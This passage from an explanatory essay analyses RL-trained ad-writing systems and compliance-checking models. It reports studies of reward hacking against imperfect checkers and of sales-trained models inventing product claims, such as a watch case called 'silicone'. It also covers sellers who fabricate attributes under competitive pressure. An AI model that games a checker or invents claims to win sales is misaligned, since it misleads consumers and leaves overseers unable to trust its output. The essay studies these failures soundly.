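Liu and colleagues give a smaller example of the same effect, in which two candidates whose scores differ by one point produce the same signals as two whose scores differ by two. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies errors in the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that this is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together, and its chatbots mostly did better without the division. If Tencent's coherence judge wrongly marks one rewrite as having lost information, that error could become the whole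 signal for the group.

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. The signals would then be ±2.95 in the first group and ±0.25 in the second. The half point would matter much less, but it would still favour "helps skin look younger".

Training discourages the cautious rewrite only when failures become rare. If one rewrite fails, three cautious ones earn 5.5 and four others earn 6.0, the signals are about −2.63, +0.22 and +0.49, so training encourages both accepted versions.

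A strict checker could also change which version earns more. Suppose a wording that keeps the message passes with probability *p*, earning 6.0 if it passes and 0.1 if it fails. Its expected reward is 0.1 + 5.9*p*, which exceeds the cautious version's 5.5 only if *p* is above about 92%. The formula therefore favours keeping an unsupported message only when the rewriter can find a wording that almost always passes.

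The half point is useful if the company has tested its cream, because it discourages the rewriter from deleting a true and informative claim. A narrower claim that the company can prove may also earn the full 6.0. But the reward is the same whether or not the company has evidence, so the rewriter cannot learn from it to keep supported claims and drop unsupported ones.

### What the tests measured

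Chen and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 ads held out of training. They call a rewrite "qualified" if it is both compliant and coherent.

| System | Compliant | Sentences edited per ad | Fluent and faithful | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 50.28% | 8.20 | 45.07% | 22.66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.05% | 6.24 | 97.98% | 74.43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with lessons | 84.84% | 8.63 | 89.41% | 75.21% |
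| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 82.58% | 7.70 | 87.48% | 72.23% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for compliance | 89.94% | 11.28 | 86.14% | 77.47% |
| The same, plus minimal edits | 83.43% | 6.31 | 87.95% | 73.37% |
| The same, plus coherence | 83.14% | 6.56 | 92.84% | 77.19% |
| The full system, with two stages | 85.50% | 7.49 | 94.70% | 81.02% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of usable rewrites by almost nine percentage points over fine-tuning alone, too large a difference to put down to chance with 1,000 ads. The compliance gain of about three points is less certain. The system also beat Gemini, which had helped write its training examples, on both measures.

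Rewarding only compliance and the basic format produced the highest compliance rate, but that version changed more than 11 sentences per ad. The full system preserved more of the original, and its compliance rate was about four points lower. Tencent's engineers accepted the lower rate to get rewrites that advertisers would be more likely to want.

Adding the coherence reward made rewrites about five points more faithful but hardly changed the compliance rate. The rewriter may have found milder claims that were acceptable in substance, or it may have got better at wording the old claim in a way the checker accepts, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

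Chen and colleagues do not say who or what judged compliance in these tests. If the checker that supplied the training reward also judged the tests, the figures measure how well the rewriter satisfies that checker, and an independent reviewer might disagree with many of its verdicts. The coherence scores have a similar problem, because Gemini 3 Flash graded the test rewrites using the rubric that defines the training reward and gave its own rewrites the highest score.

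The live test provides evidence from outside this loop. For three days, Tencent compared the full system with the fine-tuned model on its advertising platform. The full system's compliance rate was 86.53%, against 83.91% for the fine-tuned model, and advertisers adopted the full system's rewrites 21% more often. Tencent kept the absolute adoption rates confidential, so the increase could be from 10% to about 12%, for example, or from 50% to about 60%.

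Adoption is good evidence that advertisers liked the rewrites, but they may have liked some because the unsupported claim was still there. None of the tests included comparing a rewrite with the company's evidence, checking whether it was true, asking consumers what they took it to mean, or having a lawyer review it. So the 85.50% compliance rate does not put an upper limit on the share of accepted rewrites that displaced a violation.

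### Superlatives and exaggeration

The system's success varied considerably among the four policies it was trained on.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuned only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative claims | 70.88% | 98.90% | 98.90% |
| Absolute claims | 67.95% | 94.87% | 96.58% |
| Quantitative claims | 69.32% | 91.63% | 93.63% |
| Misleading exaggeration | 31.10% | 69.77% | 76.16% |

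The overall rate of 85.50% is lower than the average of the four rates in the last column, perhaps because some ads break several policies and must satisfy all of them.

These results suggest that rules about words are easier to satisfy than rules about meaning. A rewriter can usually fix "We are the No.1 education app" by removing the ranking. Fixing a misleading exaggeration requires judging what the product can plausibly do and how viewers will understand the claim. The exaggeration policy was the hardest to satisfy at every stage, though the gap between it and the superlatives policy shrank from about 40 points before training to 23 afterwards. Reinforcement learning added nothing for superlatives but more than six points for exaggeration.

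However, the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The exaggerated ads may have been worse to begin with, or the checker may wrongly reject more of their rewrites. Absolute claims also don't fully fit the pattern. Tencent's example calls a cosmetic "essential for every woman", and the same idea is easy to express in other words, yet the system's success rate on absolute claims was almost 97%.

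A high pass rate may be a warning sign. If the checker accepts nearly every ad that no longer contains a superlative, the rewriter has many ways to keep the underlying claim. The lower pass rate for exaggeration could mean that the checker recognises and rejects some weaker versions of the same promise, which would make displacement harder under that policy. Testing this explanation would require examining the accepted rewrites.

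China's ban on superlatives in ads covers more than a fixed list of words. SAMR's 2023 guidelines extend it to terms with the same or a similar meaning, so "First Choice" might break it too. According to 李 and colleagues, officials have also considered whether the term describes the advertised product and whether it disparages competitors by implying that they are inferior. A rewriter that passes Tencent's checker 98.90% of the time has learned what that checker accepts, which may differ from what a Chinese official would accept.

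That line can also move when the rules change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the rewriter for one moderation system and a fixed set of policies, and that adapting it to new rules may require new data and further training. SAMR's June 2026 restrictions on market rankings, for example, could make some of what the rewriter learned obsolete.

### Training against an imperfect checker

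Tencent's checker is an imperfect reward because it only approximates what its designers want. When training keeps raising such a reward after progress toward the real goal has stalled or reversed, researchers call it *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. No one has published an experiment on this problem with ad rewriters, but researchers have studied it closely in tasks where they know the right answer.

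In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a series of digits according to rules. The checker examined only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were entirely correct.

The experiment made cheating unusually easy. Besides providing the hint, the researchers included wrong answers that pass the checker among the model's first training examples. The result shows how much acceptance and correctness can differ when a checker examines only part of the answer, but it doesn't predict how much they differ in advertising.

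The effect of training depends heavily on how common accepted errors are at the start. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of rewrites and 10% of those are unlawful. Then 72% of all rewrites are both accepted and lawful. If training raises acceptance to 90% but the unlawful share of accepted rewrites grows to 25%, the share that is both accepted and lawful falls to 67.5%. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simpler learning system, correctness improved along with acceptance when accepted errors began at 10%, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%. The starting share for Tencent's rewriter is unknown.

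The kind of error matters too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In the simplest analysis, they multiply the training signal by

*J* = 1 − (rate of wrong acceptances) − (rate of wrong rejections)

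A checker that wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones has a *J* of 0.7, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards.

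Errors that a model can trigger at will are much more dangerous. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's first-attempt accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a reliable checker. But when a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

If a checker wrongly accepts "helps skin look younger" from a company without evidence, it will probably accept the same words every time, so a rewriter can learn to produce them. It is less clear why training would favor these words, because an honest rewrite can also pass. In Tencent's case, the extra incentive is the half point for keeping the message.

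Access-control rules, which decide what software may do, allow a more precise test because a program can calculate exactly which facts justify each decision. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain such decisions by citing the relevant facts. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were sufficient, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model began citing as many facts as it could, in one case eight when only three mattered. The checker's average score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact checker instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

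The true score ended lower than with the exact checker in all ten repetitions, and clearly lower in seven, although the size of the loss varied. Other imperfect checkers, including one that used a language model as a judge, did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues say this is because those checkers, despite their errors, still mostly scored better explanations above worse ones.

In the cream example, the lawful rewrite, "treat yourself", should score higher than the unlawful one if the company has no evidence. If Tencent's checker accepts both, it would give them the same score, and the full reward would rank the unlawful rewrite higher, at 6.0 against 5.5. Before training a model, Tencent could test for this error by counting how often it occurs in a sample of rewrites whose legal status it already knows.

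Arunkumar and colleagues also found that when a checker rewarded only the right decision, almost every answer soon passed, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no training signal. Tencent's formula avoids this in stage two because the smaller rewards still vary after every rewrite has passed. The model therefore keeps learning, but what it learns at that point is unrelated to compliance.

### Would a better checker be enough?

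A more accurate checker would reduce some of these errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with another model as the judge, awarding points from a list of criteria. Of the points the model had newly learned to earn from a weak judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

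But even the strong judge could not make up for an incomplete list of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the points rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and few penalised errors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition and relied on AI judges throughout, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems.

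Tencent's published policies are similarly incomplete. They contain no criterion for evidence, and a more accurate checker would not add one.

Tencent also could not find the displaced violations from its training records alone. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a checker that never rejects a correct answer. The ads, verdicts, rewards and changes to the model would be the same whether every accepted rewrite was lawful or, say, a third were not, so no analysis of those records could tell the two cases apart.

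A good checker can look bad when the rewriter succeeds at one part of the task. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied tasks with two requirements. Suppose an ad must contain no superlatives and have adequate evidence. Once a rewriter has removed nearly all superlatives, most of the remaining unlawful ads are those that lack evidence, and a superlative detector cannot tell them from lawful ones.

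A common measure of a detector's quality is the probability that it ranks a random lawful ad above a random unlawful one, with ties counting as half. For a perfect superlative detector, this probability is 1 − *q*/2, where *q* is the share of unlawful ads that contain no superlative. If *q* is 96%, the detector scores 0.52, barely better than a coin toss, although it makes no mistakes. An engineer who retrained it because of that score could make it worse at finding superlatives. Cieślak and Łubiński saw this kind of damage when they retrained a detector in an experiment with electrocardiogram data.

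Information from outside the checker can correct the training. Moya and colleagues compared a random quarter of the accepted digit answers with the correct ones and used the results to adjust the model. It then got 95.2% of answers entirely right, close to the 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. For an ad, the equivalent check would require the company's evidence and, where the message is unclear, a copy test.

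## What happens when a model is also rewarded for selling

Tencent's reward formula has no term for clicks or sales. Some other companies do train ad-writing models on commercial results, which could lead a model to make unsupported claims even if no checker ever rejected an ad, because a made-up feature may win customers.

### Pitches for simulated customers

El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch for each product. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

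Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, each described in a short biography. One of them was Dorothy, who lives in Kansas and has to get back to her aunt and uncle. Each customer read two pitches for the same product, wrote down some thoughts and chose which pitch to buy from.

El and Zou used two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate whichever pitch most customers had chosen. *Text feedback* added a second task, predicting what each customer would write about the two pitches. These comments can show which part of the winning pitch appealed to customers, which their choices alone don't reveal. El and Zou trained on 1,024 products and tested on 1,024 others.

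One product was a protective case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch made no claim about materials. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

"High-quality materials" is probably puffery, but "silicone" is an objective claim. The case may be silicone, and a seller whose records show this could lawfully say so. The model had only the description, so it was guessing or making something up. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks whether an agent knows the truth before measuring its honesty under commercial incentives. Telling a guess from a lie would be useful to engineers, since better product data might prevent only the guess.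 It matters less to the FTC, which judges an ad by what consumers are likely to take from it.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect misrepresentation. They took the wording of their question from Section 5, asking whether a pitch would recommend, justify or minimise conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. This wording is odd because a pitch that invents a feature is itself deceptive rather than a recommendation to deceive. Still, the detector agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 pitches, catching eight of ten misrepresentations and wrongly flagging none of the ten honest pitches.

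### Three more pitches in a thousand

El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

| Model and training | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
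| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

The 14.0% is a relative increase, and the share of flagged pitches itself rose by about a third of a percentage point. The 6.3 is the trained model's margin over an even split, in percentage points. Total sales could not rise, because every customer bought exactly one of the two products.

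The detector judged each set of pitches three times. In the first run, the flagged share rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. In the other two, it was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the first run. The validation also included only ten honest pitches, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%. With so few pitches flagged overall, false alarms at that rate could account for most of them.

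El and Zou repeated the training with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose again in all four comparisons, which makes the direction of the effect more believable. The clearest case was Llama with text feedback, where the flagged share rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and was higher than the untrained model's in every run.

Several results don't fit the theory well. Qwen had the largest relative increases in the table but gained almost no sales, so success with customers can't be the whole explanation. In a parallel task, where the models wrote social media posts about news articles, invented figures became more common with Qwen but less common with Llama. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, even though simulated users liked its posts more. El and Zou also compared the trained models only with the untrained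 ones, and not with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches, which would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself.

Misrepresentation was also too rare to explain Llama's sales gain. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.32 of the 5.93 percentage points that Llama's share of choices rose with text feedback. Nearly all of the gain must have come from pitches the detector didn't flag. If the same is true elsewhere, a company could block the invented claims and lose very few sales.

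El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches for 49 products to 38 human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This closely matches the simulation, though it is less certain than if 925 different people had each made one choice. The result shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people were responding to false claims or would have kept buying after discovering one.

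### Clicks on Facebook

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions of an ad. The first models behind the tool learned by imitating selected examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks and tested on real advertisers.

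Meta's engineers started with about 7 million pairs of old ads that were identical except for their text. They trained a reward model to give each text a score *r*, so that the probability of the first text getting the higher click rate is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the more successful one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. On new pairs, the reward model gave a higher score to the more successful text about 57% of the time. The engineers then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring text more likely, with a penalty for length.

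For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The click rate was roughly 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations with AdLlama, probably because they liked its suggestions better.

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of truthfulness or policy compliance, so the extra clicks could have come from clearer writing, bolder claims or both. Viewers click before they have tried the product, so a false promise earns the same reward as an equally attractive true one.

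The experiment had some safeguards. The training examples were ads that had already run on Facebook, so they had presumably passed its review, and AdLlama's suggestions ran only if an advertiser selected them. The engineers also found that too much training raised the score but made the text repetitive or irrelevant. They chose a version from before this happened, though a missing product test is harder to spot than repetitive text.

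### Sales and compliance in one reward

The Chinese search company Baidu rewarded its ad-writing model for both sales and compliance. *RELATE* reports the results as engineers added the rewards one at a time. The table gives the predicted conversion rate, which is the share of views expected to lead to a click and then to a result such as a purchase. The quality score combines factual correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims.

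| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system, with some penalties tied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate and cut the quality score by a quarter. This is more direct evidence than El and Zou's that a commercial reward can make an ad's content worse, because the two versions of the model differ only in that reward. However, the score does not measure unsupported claims separately, and part of the drop may come from ads that were less relevant to the user's search.

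Adding a reward for quality repaired the damage, but predicted conversions fell from 0.320% to 0.184%. On Baidu's live platform, the full system's conversion rate was still 9.19% above that of an older model, and 93.98% of its ads passed the automated screening, compared with 82.70% for its immediate predecessor.

So a company can improve sales and its compliance rate together by rewarding both. But Baidu's compliance reward has the same gap as Tencent's. It penalises blacklisted words, exaggerations that resemble past violations and statements that contradict common knowledge. It would not penalise a plausible claim that the company has no evidence for, and the reward for conversions would favour such a claim if it helped sell the product.

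### Sellers with something to lose

El and Zou's simulated customers chose once and never found out whether the pitch was true. Real customers can return a product, complain or warn others, and regulators can fine the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information. Nobody appears to have repeated their training experiment with such penalties, but studies from 2026 have tested how models behave as sellers when lying is penalised.

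Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four language models write competing product listings from real brand catalogues. Each model saw only some of a product's attributes and could add others. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added under competitive pressure had no support in the catalogue. These rates aren't comparable with El and Zou's, because they count only added attributes, and the gaps in the product data encouraged the models to add them. But they show that competitive pressure in a prompt can lead models to invent attributes even without sales training.

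Yang and colleagues then lowered a seller's star rating when customers complained, which reduced its sales. This penalty alone hardly changed how much the models invented. It reduced invention once the system also sent a note after each drop, prompting the model to reconsider what it had just done, though the note never mentioned honesty. With the penalty, the note and a memory of past drops, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed models, which had invented less to begin with.

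Complaints are a poor guide to claims that buyers can't check. In the formula Yang and colleagues use, a seller who invents a share *f* of its added claims gets complaints at a rate of about

*D* = *p*·*f* + *s*·(1 − *f*)

where *p* is the probability that a misled buyer complains and *s* is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. Suppose *s* is 5% and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of up to 7.5%, to protect honest sellers. If half of misled buyers complain, a seller can invent about 6% of its added claims without penalty. If only 10% complain, it can invent half of them. Few Aspercreme users, for example, would have had any reason to complain.

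In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a deposit instead. Their sellers and buyers were all GPT-4o. A seller earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. When only ratings discouraged cheating, sellers misrepresented an average of about 46 sales per run. When sellers could also attach an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim, the average fell to 14. Lei and colleagues say that a deposit also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment with human buyers.

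With the deposit, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars, where *p* is now the chance of a successful challenge. Honesty pays better once *p* exceeds 25%. If the chance were only 1%, the deposit would have to exceed $200 to have the same effect. In Lei and colleagues' study, buyers learned a product's true quality as soon as they bought it, so they could easily make a successful challenge. A buyer of skin cream usually has no way to learn whether the company ran a trial.

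*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable increase in deception among agents whose revenue had fallen over three days, although an increase might be expected if commercial pressure drives deception. These agents' odds of sending a misaligned message were 0.85 times those of other agents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 2.45, so the study could have missed a doubling of the odds.

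### From sales pitches to rewritten ads

None of these experiments involved a model that repairs rejected ads. Their results on sales pitches may not apply to Tencent's rewriter, because it is not rewarded for sales, makes few edits and starts from an advertiser's own words.

Commercial pressure could still influence the model indirectly. Advertisers adopted rewrites from *R^3* 21% more often than those from the earlier model, and they presumably prefer rewrites they expect to increase sales. If Tencent used adoption rates as a reward or to choose between future models, it would favour persuasive rewrites even without measuring sales.

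Even a small reward for clicks could have a large effect, because the standard version of Tencent's training method magnifies small differences in reward between rewrites of the same ad. If eight rewrites all passed the checker and kept the ad's message, an extra 0.1 points for the four with the highest predicted click rates would be the only difference in reward the model could learn from.

Tencent's coherence judge might not stop an invented feature either. Its criteria don't mention adding a false fact, and they give full credit for making the message "clearer and more impactful". A rewriter that falsely described a watch case as silicone might therefore receive no penalty.

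Penalties give the advertiser a reason to reject such a rewrite, but they affect the rewriter only if someone builds them into its training or instructions. A complaint or an FTC investigation may come months after the ad runs, but the training reward arrives as soon as the checker and the judge have scored the text. In Yang and colleagues' market, the model itself lost sales within a round or two, yet this penalty had little effect until a note prompted the model to reconsider.

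## Whether compliance models use the rule they are given

Tencent and Baidu both train ad-writing models on the verdicts of automated checkers, so what those models learn depends on how the checkers decide. A checker might apply the written policy to each ad, or it might reject ads that resemble those reviewers rejected before, regardless of the policy. Either kind of checker could do well on an ordinary accuracy test.

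Judging compliance takes at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. A model reviewing the lotion ad "Get slim legs right away" has to recall or look up the rule on misleading claims, apply it to the words of the ad, and notice if the answer depends on a fact that nobody has provided, such as whether the company tested the lotion.

### Recalling a rule

Recent models are good at finding and restating rules. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI assistants 110 questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Another model graded each answer against a checklist written by experts. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 of its judgments and agreed with all of them.

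OpenAI's gpt-5.5 satisfied the whole checklist on 89% of the questions, using a simple search tool that retrieved five excerpts per question. It cited 98.5% of the expected articles and annexes, and 90.5% when the paragraph number also had to match. Its score barely changed when a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. Only two of the five specialised products in the test consistently did better.

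The assistants had more difficulty combining several provisions. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. In 39 of 48 gradings, the answer failed to identify the articles on the obligations of both providers and deployers. The assistants fell short on about 31% of the questions experts had rated hard and 17% of the easy ones, but the hard questions also had longer checklists, which may explain the gap.

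### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

A model that can recite a rule may still ignore it when judging a case. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. They gave five models about 3,900 cases from 20 areas of law and platform policy, including European data protection law, money laundering, and the policies of Google and Reddit. Each prompt contained a rule and a case description, and the model had to answer "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

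The researchers then repeated the test with three altered prompts. They deleted the rule in one, replaced it with a rule from a different area in another, and reversed it in the third by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They skipped the reversal for rules that contained neither word.

*Rule sensitivity* is the share of verdicts that change. If *V*(*d*, *R*) is the model's verdict on case *d* under rule *R*, and *R*′ is the altered rule, each test scores

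*S* = 1 if *V*(*d*, *R*) ≠ *V*(*d*, *R*′), and 0 otherwise

A model's overall sensitivity is the average of these scores. For example, one case in the source dataset is about WhatsApp, which sent European users' personal data to the United States. The rule gives people a right to be informed of the safeguards that protect such transfers. Suppose a model answers as follows.

| Rule in the prompt | Hypothetical verdict | Score |
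|---|---|---|
| Users shall have the right to be informed | Non-compliant | – |
| None | Non-compliant | 0 |
| An unrelated rule from GitHub's policies | Compliant | 1 |
| Users shall not have the right to be informed | Non-compliant | 0 |

The model's sensitivity on this case is one third. Its last answer is the most suspicious, because a company cannot break this rule by withholding information that users have no right to.

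The real models changed their verdicts much less often than that.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule reversed | Overall sensitivity | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
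| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The four general-purpose models were right about 90% to 92% of the time with the rule, and about as often without it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, deleting the rule turned 187 right answers into wrong ones and, judging by the accuracy figures, about 50 wrong answers into right ones. For Qwen, 94 right answers became wrong and about 110 wrong ones became right, so it was slightly more accurate without the rule.

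Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier that Meta trained to detect 14 fixed categories of harmful content. Sadhu and colleagues put the regulatory rule in place of one of those categories. The model then answered "compliant" about 98% of the time, which explains its low sensitivity and 51% accuracy. This is a reason not to adapt a safety filter in this way, but it provides little evidence about classifiers trained on advertising policy.

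Even a perfect judge would not have a sensitivity of 100%, because a company that obeys one rule is usually not breaking an unrelated one, so the verdict need not change after a swap. About half of the cases were violations, and a careful judge might change its verdict on most of those. Its sensitivity to swaps would then be somewhere near 50%, compared with 8% to 12% for the general-purpose models.

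If deleting the rule from the prompt barely changes a model's answers, the model may be applying data protection law from memory, having learned it in general training. Relying on memory is harder to justify when the prompt contains a reversed rule and asks about compliance with "the stated rule".

### Cases where the rule mattered

Sadhu and colleagues also examined the cases in which deleting the rule turned a right answer into a wrong one. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of verdicts, depending on the model. They conclude that models do use the rule when the answer depends on it.

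The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The 100% figure is for Llama Guard and covers only 49 cases. It probably reached its rare "non-compliant" verdicts on those cases and went back to "compliant" after any change. The general-purpose models changed 73% to 78% of their verdicts, but if each model's new verdicts had been shuffled randomly among the cases, 67% to 72% would still have differed from the originals. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its chance level, at 78% against 67%.

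The researchers' choice of cases also makes a high figure likely. They chose cases whose verdict had changed when the right rule was removed, and swapping in another rule also removes the right one. So the test shows that the models sometimes depended on having the right rule in the prompt, but not that they understood it. Reversing the rule is a better test of understanding, and on the same cases it changed only 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 31 to 53 cases per model.

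This weakness would cause the most trouble where a policy departs from common sense. A model that judges ads by whether they look dishonest might accept a truthful "Number 1" claim that TikTok forbids, or a documented student count that Tencent forbids.

Sadhu and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy, which was to tell the models to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases that had shown no sensitivity. There was little room for improvement on those cases, because the models whose scores they report already got about 92% of them right.

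The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the general-purpose models that separates compliant from non-compliant cases. Altering the rule shifted this pattern by only 13% to 23% of its usual strength, though the rule may still influence other parts of the model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), by the same team, concludes that detectors built on such internal signals respond more to a general impression of risk than to the relation between the rule and the case.

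### Cases that give away the answer

How much we can infer about models from these results depends on the cases, which come from a dataset that Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe in *OmniCompliance-100K*. The dataset pairs 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies with 106,009 cases. For each rule, an AI agent running Grok-4.1 searched the web for eight to ten real examples, such as fines, investigations and instances of good practice. If it found no exact match, its instructions allowed it to use "closely analogous" cases. The agent then described each case's background in neutral language, put the outcome in a separate field and labelled the case "VIOLATES" or "COMPLIES".

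The labels draw on enforcement material, but a model assigned them. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics rated whether the rule was relevant in 2,220 cases, and the average score was about 92%. They did not check whether the labels were right, and some look doubtful. One case is labelled as the French company Mistral AI violating a California law on AI transparency by publishing too little about a model it released in late 2023, although California's governor did not sign that law until September 2025.

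Some descriptions almost state the verdict. One rule bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. The matching case is a border surveillance project whose description says its guidelines limited its use to exceptional cases, "avoiding prohibited law enforcement in internal public spaces". In another case, a university dismissed a student from an athletic training program after she told her supervisors she was pregnant. Most people could guess that label without reading the discrimination statute. Models may also remember well-known cases from their training data.

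The benchmark results suggest that many cases are easy. A Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters scored 88.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while Grok-4.1, which had assigned the labels, scored 85.6%. The prompt that Hu and colleagues publish includes an instruction to consider the case and the rule, but it has a slot only for the case. If they used the prompt as printed, the models got these scores without seeing any rule.

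So part of the low sensitivity comes from the dataset. If nearly anyone can guess the verdict from the description, deleting the rule should not change a model's answer. Easy cases are less of a justification for ignoring a reversed rule, because the reversal often makes the obvious verdict wrong.

Another flaw, which Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompts included only the first 300 characters of each rule. One rule in the dataset covers deadlines for exchanging information between financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions. Its first 300 characters explain why deadlines are useful. The instruction to notify the other agency when a deadline can't be met comes later, so no model in the test could have applied it. If a rule's only "must" came after the first 300 characters, reversing it may not have changed the prompt.

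Rule sensitivity was higher on two other datasets, though the researchers tested only Llama-3.3-70B on them. It was 25.5% on tax and privacy questions from LegalBench, but the model's accuracy there was no better than chance, so some of its changed answers may have been guesses. It was 31.8% on ContractNLI, with 78.6% accuracy. In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a contract supports or contradicts a given statement, which takes the place of the rule. The ContractNLI result is better evidence that a model can use what it is given when the case alone doesn't suggest an answer. All five models are open models from 2024, and stronger ones might score differently.

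### Rules that a judge has to read

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a customer service benchmark, comes closer to testing whether newer models use the rules they are given. It contains 318 conversations between customers and simulated agents of airlines, insurers and healthcare companies. A judge model receives a conversation and the company's guidelines. For each of the agent's turns, it has to identify the guideline that applies and decide whether the agent broke it.

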